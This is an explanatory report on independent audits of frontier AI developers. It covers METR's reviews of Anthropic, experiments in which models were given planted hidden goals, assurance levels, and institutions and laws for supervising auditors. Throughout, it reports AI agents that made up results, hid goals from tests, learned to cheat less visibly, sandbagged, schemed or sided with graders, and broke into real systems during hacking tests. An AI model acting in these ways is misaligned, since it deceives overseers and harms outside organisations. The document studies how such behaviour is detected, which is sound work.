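The evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited capabilities was thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Even if the answers are taken at face value, the sample is small. If the 16 were a random sample, as many as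 17% of all staff could hold the opposite view.

METR's main objection concerned Anthropic's tests for harmful goals, which had missed minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that METR knew about. METR suspected that there was more. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so a clean result may show only how a model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the tests.

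METR still accepted the overall conclusion, in part because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it reasoned similarly about automated research. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Among other problems, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

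These are reasonable grounds, but they became available only after the release. A reviewer who had to approve the model beforehand would have had a much weaker case. METR also doesn't give a probability for "very low", so its conclusion can't be compared with the limits that other industries use.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors' access improved considerably during 2026. In February and March, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could begin operating outside their developers' control. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information.

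METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the problem affects more than one developer. But the count doesn't measure how often such incidents happen, and, as with employers' injury logs, a company that keeps careful records will appear to have more incidents than one that does not.

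METR's November assessment examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth. Anthropic's early warning threshold is the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's progress, and Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with the people who build them. METR's access had some limits, but Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected.

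METR plotted the test scores of Anthropic's models, including three that were more capable than any the public had seen. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After considering other evidence, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

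The numbers help explain why METR called it only "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone brings the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. This is just below double, and the true figure could be well above or below it. The estimates also describe October, while METR's verdict was about the models of mid-July, when AI's contribution was probably smaller.

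Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The evidence METR could publish includes an estimate by employees who used the best internal model that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

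The assessment was thorough, but by the time METR published its verdict on the July models, Anthropic had finished training two more.

Other work from the same period was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it made no redactions. An "external review by METR" can therefore mean 11 weeks with internal data or a careful reading of one document, and readers have to check the terms to know which.

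Anthropic has given six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of confidential information. People in the field call such assessors *embedded evaluators*. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with.

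CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents during a three-week pilot in the summer of 2026. It adds that they published only a broad summary and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a longer programme. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo has promised two reports. It may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi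 welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that these terms give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. METR's experience in 2025, when it got only one of the interviews it wanted, partly supports him, although its most useful discovery came from written questions. Chiodo also warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. More access may therefore help auditors find problems but make some of them less willing to report them.

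### Experiments with planted flaws

An assessment of a real model cannot show how often auditors miss flaws, because nobody knows how many flaws the model has. Researchers can measure this by planting a flaw themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim.

Developers often train a model using a *reward model*, a second system that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues invented a list of odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as for chocolate in recipes. They used made-up documents to teach a model about these preferences, then trained it to satisfy them and not to admit doing so. Four teams who did not know about this hidden aim then investigated the model. The three teams that could study its internals and training data found the aim, while the fourth,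 which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

The result is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden aim, and it suggests that access matters. It is weak evidence of how reliably auditors succeed, because three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. A team with that rate would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, while an auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find.

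Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic set AI agents the same problem. An agent working alone found the hidden aim in 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%. AI auditors are cheap enough to run in large numbers, but on these figures one clean report is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

*AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Success depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. An AI auditor did better against models that had learned it from made-up documents than against models that had learned it from examples, and worse against models trained more thoroughly not to confess. Giving the auditor better tools did not always help, because some tools that worked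 well on their own helped it little in a full investigation.

The 2025 experiments relied on made-up documents, so they may have tested a comparatively easy case. METR had already made a similar criticism. It was not surprised that auditors could catch behaviour so common and so easy to trigger, especially when they could read the training data. It wanted to know whether auditors would catch rarer or more sophisticated behaviour, and thought the experiments gave little evidence about that.

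A flaw that arises by accident might be easier to find, because nobody has deliberately trained the model to conceal it, though ordinary training can also teach concealment. Anthropic penalised Opus 4 when it caught the model cheating on its training tasks, and METR warned that this could teach a model to cheat less visibly rather than to stop.

The misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests missed in Opus 4.6 also shows that auditors overlook unplanted flaws, although nobody can say how often. Auditors can reasonably use planted flaws to compare methods and set a minimum standard. A method that misses most planted flaws should inspire little confidence when it finds nothing in a real model, but one that catches them all could still miss other kinds of flaw.

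### When the tests caused harm

Testing can itself do damage. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four occasions when its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The tests should have confined the models to simulated targets, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected to the open internet while their instructions said they were not. This was a common-cause failure across tests of different models, since one outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

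Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing 141,006 test sessions (*Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, The Straits Times). It began the review only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The three cases amount to about one in 47,000 sessions. An auditor who read 1,000 sessions at random would have had a 2% chance of finding any of them, and would have had to read about 89,000 for a 95% chance. The review also left out a set of sessions by mistake. Anthropic checked them in August and found the fourth case, which had happened in January.

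In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the exercise before it attacked somebody else's system. It almost never considered that the target might lie outside the exercise. Anthropic's own assessment is that this case is less worrying than the other three, and that many of these behaviours have changed considerably as its training has evolved. The company has engaged METR to investigate all four cases for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

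The January case also weakens some of the evidence behind METR's review of Opus 4.6. In March, METR took reassurance from weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic had not yet discovered that an early version of the model had already broken into an outsider's system. METR's conclusion may still be right, since a model that mistakes a real target for part of an exercise is not committing sabotage. But a lack of known incidents is reassuring only if someone has looked for them properly. In 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and to share the records with reviewers. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on all developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

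## What should an audit of a frontier AI company be able to conclude?

Readers learn little from the word "review" about how closely METR, for example, looked at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor would state a level with each conclusion, so that readers know how much work supports it and what the auditor took on trust.

An assurance level indicates how much confidence to place in an audit's findings, not how safe the company is. If a company advertises its level without the audit's conclusion, customers learn only how thorough the audit was.

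### The four levels

The table gives the January 2026 estimates by Brundage and colleagues. They call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Length of the audit | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
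| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. The company lets the auditor send prompts to several versions of the system, read its written reasoning, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It also gives the auditor an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes some attempts to break the safeguards, and interviews key staff. After three weeks, the auditor might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

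That conclusion resembles limited assurance in finance. Such an audit can find abilities that appear in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can easily miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, or a system the company did not mention, because the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. Fortune (2026) likens AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. Some of these go deeper than the minimum. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, for example, METR read an unredacted draft of a critique by the company's own stress-testing team.

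An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. The company gives the auditor partial access to the inner workings of its main systems, samples of its training and testing logs, full safety cases, and records of past incidents and computing use. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff in several departments to compare written policy with practice. The auditor also looks for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, and checks that the model under test is the one customers use. A typical conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules.

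An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable tests. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively lying, so a company could hide an entire training run.

AAL-3 removes most of that trust. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists, and may examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. Automated monitoring flags changes in the company's models. The auditor also tracks what the company's chips are doing (*compute accounting*) to check for large undisclosed training runs, and could then conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. Someone who tampered with the monitoring might still deceive the auditor. An AAL-3 audit also cannot rule out weaknesses that nobody in the industry has discovered.

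Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea for AAL-4 from arms control. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can, such as two rival governments that have agreed on limits for AI. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. They might conclude that a company has obeyed an agreed ban on training its models for certain dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks. The teams could still miss an entirely new method of evasion.

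Even this conclusion is about compliance with a restriction. None of the four example conclusions gives a probability of harm, so an auditor could not use any of them to show that a developer meets a numerical risk limit.

### Has anyone reached AAL-2?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. No assessment from before mid-2026 appears to have claimed AAL-2.

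The closest candidate for an AAL-2 audit is METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR could read the internal models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the pilot assessed four companies between 16 February and 16 March, whereas AAL-2 calls for months of work at one. It also examined only one danger, AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR's later study of Anthropic lasted long enough, but it came out in November and focused on automated research.

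METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic has some features of AAL-3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with six METR researchers as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. The architecture exception is enough to rule out AAL-3, because an auditor at that level would have full access to the models.

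Anthropic has its own three-tier system for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The tiers describe what evaluators may see and publish, not how confident they are in their conclusions. Even an evaluator with an office and a company laptop can support only a narrow conclusion after examining one question for a week.

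### Access without giving away secrets

An auditor who tests a model through the developer's service has to send the developer the test questions. The developer could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and future scores would mean little. The auditor could avoid this by running the model elsewhere, but then the developer would have to hand over the model, its most valuable property.

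In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried a way around this with Google. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the AAL proposal, founded AVERI that January, mainly to promote auditing rather than to become an auditor, as Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the trial as the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model in the frontier class. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises the technical report, and the procedure was roughly as follows:

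1. AVERI and Google agreed on the software that would run the test. Each could hide secret parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts used only approved functions that could not connect to the network.
2. A secure computer produced cryptographic evidence that it was running the agreed software.
3. The encrypted questions and the model went into a sealed area of that computer, where neither party could read the other's material.
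4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. It then sent Google a confidential report.

The method worked, but AVERI still had to trust Google. Some of Google's code could not go through the agreed inspection, and Google's own services helped verify the secure computer. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small enough to run on one chip, so the method has not yet been shown to work on the largest systems. The technical report says that the method added less than 5% to the computing and that most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. Nobody published a safety score for the model.

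A private exam makes a test score more trustworthy, but it does not show the auditor how the company makes decisions. To learn that, auditors need documents and interviews. Companies usually protect what these reveal with older methods, such as confidentiality agreements, company laptops that record what auditors do, and dividing the most sensitive material among several auditors.

### Abstraction errors

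Brundage and colleagues identify four ways in which a sound finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the whole. In the examples below, an invented company has passed an audit of its public chatbot.

- *Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible or best-behaved system. The chatbot has strong safeguards, but the company has also supplied a large customer with a version that has fewer.
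- *Configuration drift* means that the system changes after the audit. The company connects the chatbot to users' email accounts. The model is the same as before, but it can now send messages and delete files.
- *Non-compositional safety* means that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. The chatbot refuses to write a program that steals passwords, but an attacker requests it as a series of harmless-looking pieces in separate chats.
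- *Boundary mismatch* means strong security in one place and weak security in another. The company checks its customers' identities carefully, but it keeps the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An auditor who tests only the model and finds that it can help with hacking might call the company dangerous, even though the controls around the model make misuse very difficult.

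Brundage and colleagues would reduce these errors by auditing the company as a whole, including its chips and its decision-making. That takes far more access than AAL-1 provides. In the meantime, auditors can state what must be true for a finding to apply more widely. The chatbot's auditor might write that the wider conclusion holds only if the company does not run a more capable system internally and has not supplied any customer with a less protected version. A reader who knows that one of these conditions is not met can disregard the wider conclusion and keep the narrow one.

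If the company refuses access to something relevant, the auditor should report that as well. Brundage and colleagues recommend following the practice in financial auditing, where auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal.

### Why findings should expire

AI companies change their systems much more often than aircraft manufacturers do. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every week, and each update has a 2% chance of seriously weakening a safeguard. The chance that every safeguard is still intact after n weeks is 0.98ⁿ, or about 59% after six months and 35% after a year. A yearly certificate would therefore probably be wrong by the time it came up for renewal.

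Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate specify the model version, the safety settings, the ways people can use the system, and which changes are important enough to require another review. The company would normally warn the auditor before making such a change, and the certificate would be suspended or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change.

Different parts of the company need checking at different intervals. An auditor might examine its management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review each major training run, release or incident as it happens. The live service's behaviour changes so quickly that only automated monitoring can track it.

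It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system are important enough to suspend its audit certificate. If every edit to a chatbot's instructions did so, the auditor would never catch up, but if only a new model did, the company could remove a filter and keep its certificate. Financial auditors have working rules for how large an error must be to matter, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

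Newer models can also make a finding out of date before it is published, as happened with METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models. An auditor who takes months to assess one model may produce better evidence about the company's practices than about its current products.

### What one finding supports

Suppose a developer's rules allow it to release a model without extra safeguards if the model solves fewer than 100 of 200 hacking tasks. The developer reports that its new model solved 60. An AAL-2 auditor runs the tasks again and the model solves 62. The auditor also confirms that the tested model is the one customers are using, and that the responsible manager saw the results before approving the release. The auditor concludes that the tests are reproducible and that the company followed its rules.

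| Subject | What the finding supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This release | The reported score is about right, and the company did what it had promised | Whether the tasks measure real danger, whether 50% is a sensible threshold, and whether the model was sandbagging |
| Internal models | The company's release procedure has worked at least once | Whether the company tests the models that only its staff use |
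| Chance of catastrophe | The company's safety argument is less likely to rest on false data | How large the chance is |

The second row is easy to read too generously. A company that followed its rules for only half its releases would have a 50% chance of passing a check of one release chosen at random, and a better chance if it chose the release itself. Internal models may not go through a release procedure.

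For the third row, suppose a reader thought before the audit that there was a 10% chance the company had misreported its tests or broken its rules. Suppose also that the auditor would detect this 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 would have done one or the other, and the auditor would miss 20 of them. Those 20 would pass along with the 900 that had done neither, so a company that passes has a 20 in 920 chance, or about 2%, of having misreported its tests or broken its rules. The audit has reduced the reader's doubt about the company's claims by nearly four-fifths.

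The audit changes the reader's estimate of catastrophic risk much less. Suppose the reader puts the annual risk from this model at 1 in 1,000 if the company's claims are true and 1 in 100 if they are false. The audit lowers the overall estimate from about 1 in 530 to about 1 in 840. Even a perfect audit of the same claims could not lower it below 1 in 1,000, because that figure came from the reader's beliefs about what a model with this score might do. To lower it further, somebody would need a risk model of how hacking ability leads to harm.

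### Which claims can auditors settle?

Some claims about AI companies are much easier for an auditor to check than others. The table sorts several common ones by what the auditor would need to check them.

| Claim | Can an auditor settle it? |
|---|---|
| The model scored 30% on a stated test | Yes, now |
| The company followed its release rules for this model | Yes, now, if it shares the records |
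| The company's published evidence supports its conclusion | Yes, now, though the answer involves judgement |
| The company has carried out no large training runs in secret | With deeper access, including reliable compute accounting |
| The model showed no signs of deception during training that the company then trained out of sight | Partly, with access to earlier versions and training records |
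| The model has no harmful aims | No |
| No attacker will ever get past the safeguards | No |
| The annual chance of catastrophe is below 1 in a million | No |

Claims in the first group are mostly about past events that left records. An auditor can repeat a test or compare the date of an approval with the date of a release. Two auditors could still disagree about whether evidence supports a conclusion, but they can publish their reasoning for others to judge.

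The claims that need deeper access are about things the company knows and outsiders do not. To examine one of these claims, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argued in July 2026 that auditors should study a model's training as well as the finished product, according to a summary by MINT Research. Apollo expects signs of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, to peak partway through training. Later training might remove the scheming or only teach the model to hide it, and someone who tests only the final version cannot easily tell which.

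Apollo describes three kinds of access, which would let auditors test intermediate versions of the model, examine the training data and rewards, or review how staff responded to warning signs. The last matters because individually reasonable corrections can add up to a bad result. For example, a company that repeatedly finds alarming reasoning and responds by training the model on more presentable examples may end up teaching it to write presentable reasoning.

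Apollo has tried the first kind of access on a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version of the model sided with whoever was grading it, against the developer's preferences, 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Apollo had given the models further training for the experiment, so the figures don't describe a released product, but they do show that behaviour can change considerably during training. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not study how the behaviour arose in training, because the terms agreed with OpenAI excluded that question.

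More access would not be enough to show that a model has no harmful aims. By the rule of three, an auditor who saw no misbehaviour in 3,000 tests could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only for situations that the model treats like the tests. According to Apollo, auditors can still find evidence of scheming unless the model is good at choosing when to scheme and its reasoning also doesn't let observers predict what it would do in other situations. An auditor could not distinguish a model that met both conditions from one with no harmful aims.

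No auditor can show that a model has no harmful aims, but an auditor can make a weaker claim that the evidence supports. For example, the auditor might report that a method found 40 of the 50 harmful aims that researchers had planted in practice models, and found none in this model. Readers then know how well the method detects planted aims and can decide how far to trust it on aims that nobody planted. Similarly, nobody can promise that safeguards will hold against every attacker, but an auditor can report that a team of ten experts failed to break them in a month. Both claims are less reassuring than the ones they replace, but somebody could prove them wrong.

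### Are such audits scientific enough?

Some people who evaluate AI models doubt that their results predict much. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure that results apply outside the specific test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. She adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system and then to several systems working together.

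Reuel's point complicates the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to examine whole companies because tests of single models mislead. A wider audit covers more, but its measurements are less precise.

The objection applies most strongly to predictions of how a model will behave, and much less to a finding that a company skipped its own safety review, which an auditor can establish from records and interviews. For the predictions, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other sciences. Auditors would publish their tests and criteria before seeing the results, and a second auditor with the same access would try to reproduce those results. Researchers could also measure how often auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion, because frequent disagreement would show that a verdict depended heavily on who gave it.

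### Do audits give false comfort?

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl compares AI auditors with credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate bundles of loans. An agency that refused to give a risky bundle the top rating could lose the work to a more lenient competitor. Governments had certified the agencies, and investors relied on ratings that did not match the risk.

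Scholl criticizes a proposal to let governments license private verifiers and give developers certified by those verifiers some protection from lawsuits. Unlike the AAL proposal, this would make a certificate useful to a developer even if nobody believed it, so the developer would have a strong reason to look for an easy verifier. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection in exchange for shallow audits. Their levels might also help, because a report that states its scope and assumptions is harder to misread than a single rating. But a level is also a single rating, and a customer who sees "AAL-2" in an advertisement may take it for a mark of safety, just as people assume that a clean financial audit rules out fraud.

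Scholl's analogy is most worrying where companies choose and pay their auditors. Stating the limits of a conclusion does not help if the auditor reached it to please the client.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights campaign group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Gujarat trial supports her claim, since accurate reports did little about moderate polluters that the regulator rarely punished. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing cannot replace regulation.

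CDT also warns that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes and may neglect harm to civil rights and liberties. The AAL proposal is broader, covering fraud, data theft, and emotional dependence on chatbots. It does not cover slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong within its scope has not considered those changes.

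### Do they cost too much?

At the estimated prices, cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend lower assurance levels where a mistaken audit would do less harm.

Suitable auditors are harder to find than the money for an audit. A full audit needs specialists in AI, computer security, biological weapons and management, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. The developer's staff also have to spend time answering questions. If only careful companies agreed to audits, they would take on work that their less careful competitors avoided.

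Nobody can yet say whether the benefits of audits justify the expense, because the main benefit would be a lower chance of rare disasters, which is hard to measure. Audits could still save enough money to cover their cost, for example if a business customer relied on one shared report instead of investigating each developer itself.

### Should safety be proved first?

The most demanding critics think auditing starts from the wrong question. Under the refinery standard that the MIRI essay describes, a company that cannot show its next model is safe should not build it, and an auditor's finding that the company followed its own rules matters little.

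One reply is that nobody can provide such proof for a highly capable model with present methods, so the rule would amount to a ban on building one. Some of these critics would accept a ban. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should start building the necessary skills and tools now because the risks are growing, but they do not propose a ban. Their argument is a good reason to audit companies while they develop these models, but it does not show that development should continue.

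The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a rule that required proof would also require somebody independent to check the proof. An auditor can already reach one conclusion that such a rule would need, that a company has not made its case. METR reached that conclusion about Anthropic's report on automated research in May 2026, when the public had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for about three months. Under a strict burden of proof, a similar finding before release could have kept the model off the market until Anthropic produced a better argument.

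## Who checks the auditors, and what do laws and pledges require?

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic agreed to it. No law required the reviews, set qualifications for the reviewer, or obliged anyone to act on the findings. But Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028, and California has passed rules for auditors. How much anyone can trust these audits depends on who picks and pays the auditor and whether someone checks the auditor's work.

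### Choosing and paying the auditor

Usually the company picks and pays its auditor. This lets it find a firm with the right skills quickly, but it puts the auditor under the same pressure as in Gujarat and at Brumadinho. Banning fees that depend on the result stops only the crudest form of this pressure. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, whatever the auditor finds, and the auditor hopes to keep the client for ten years. An unfavorable finding in the first year could still lose the auditor the remaining $9 million.

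One remedy is to stop managers from choosing the auditor who examines their work. In publicly listed American companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee, though the company still pays it. A stronger remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor and pay from a common fund. The Gujarat trial did this as part of a package that removed most of the false passes. A levy on AI developers could pay for such a fund, but developers would probably resist having to show their secrets to a firm they had not chosen.

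### Accreditation, cooling-off periods and publication

*Accreditation* means that a recognised body checks an auditor's competence and procedures before the auditor starts work. Registration may only require an auditor to supply some information and pay a fee. Accreditation keeps out unqualified firms, but there is no agreement on what a competent auditor of frontier AI needs to know. If the accrediting body borrowed its criteria from accountancy or computer security, it could exclude researchers like those at METR, who have found some of the most important mistakes so far.

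A *cooling-off period* is a minimum gap between working for an auditor and working for a company it audits. Without one, auditors may go easy on a company they hope to work for. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. The drawbacks of such a rule are greater in AI because few people have the skills to audit it, and many of them have already worked for a developer.

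Publishing an audit report lets other experts test the auditor's reasoning. But if auditors published everything, companies would share less with them, and some findings would help attackers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scope, method and conclusion, and give the full report to a regulator. Readers still can't tell from a published report alone whether the auditor did the work properly, because most of the evidence is in files they never see.

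### How the United States supervises financial auditors

Congress created the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. A firm must now register with the PCAOB before auditing a company with shares listed in the United States. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards and can fine firms or ban them from these audits.

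Inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board visit an audit firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. They choose which audits to re-examine and read the auditor's working papers, without waiting for a complaint. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids auditors to sell most consulting services to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years.

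A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so the accounting firms do not pay for their own inspections. The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits, but not the clients' names. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control system confidential if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

The PCAOB still inspects auditors, but its position has become less secure. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and hand its duties to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the plan. The SEC's cuts to the PCAOB and replacement of most of its board have since raised doubts about its inspection results. Supervising auditors therefore leaves part of the problem unsolved, because someone must also be able to check the supervisor.

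### An equivalent for AI

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors, and part of its job would be to write standards. Company accounts are subject to accounting standards, which cover what a company must report, and auditing standards, which cover how the auditor checks it. Frontier AI has no settled version of either. An *audit standards board* could write the auditing standards. It might decide how many training logs an auditor has to sample, how large an error must be to matter, and which changes to a model require a new audit.

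Private bodies have begun to audit some aspects of AI. The American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC recently combined an established examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Their scheme does not assess a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe.

A supervisor of AI auditors would have few audits to review. Suppose 12 developers each have one audit a year, and one audit in eight is deficient, about the rate the PCAOB found at the six largest firms in 2025. Even if the supervisor re-examined all 12, there would be a 20% chance of finding no deficiency in a given year (0.875¹² ≈ 0.20). Deficiency rates would therefore be a weak measure of whether AI auditors were improving. But the supervisor could study each audit closely, which the PCAOB cannot do.

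### Private auditors or government inspectors

Governments could also send their own inspectors instead of relying on private auditors. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at each American nuclear plant. They don't depend on the plant's owner for business, and the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. A private auditor who finds something alarming at an AI company can only report it, and may need the company's consent to do so.

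Government inspection has its own weaknesses. Government inspectors are not necessarily independent, and the Japanese commission on Fukushima blamed the close relationship between TEPCO and its regulators. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and new political leadership can quickly cut the number of inspectors. Private firms can recruit faster, and a second firm can repeat the first one's work.

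Private auditors supervised by a public body are well suited to checking records, such as whether a company followed its own release rules. Government staff are better placed to run tests that need secret information, such as how weapons work or which groups want them. In the EU, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system for the US government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

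### Eight laws and pledges compared

The Illinois law is the only instrument in the table that requires a developer to hire an auditor. "Large developers" in the first three rows means companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Instrument | Who must act | From when | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
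|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | 1 January 2026 | None, but they must disclose how they use outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
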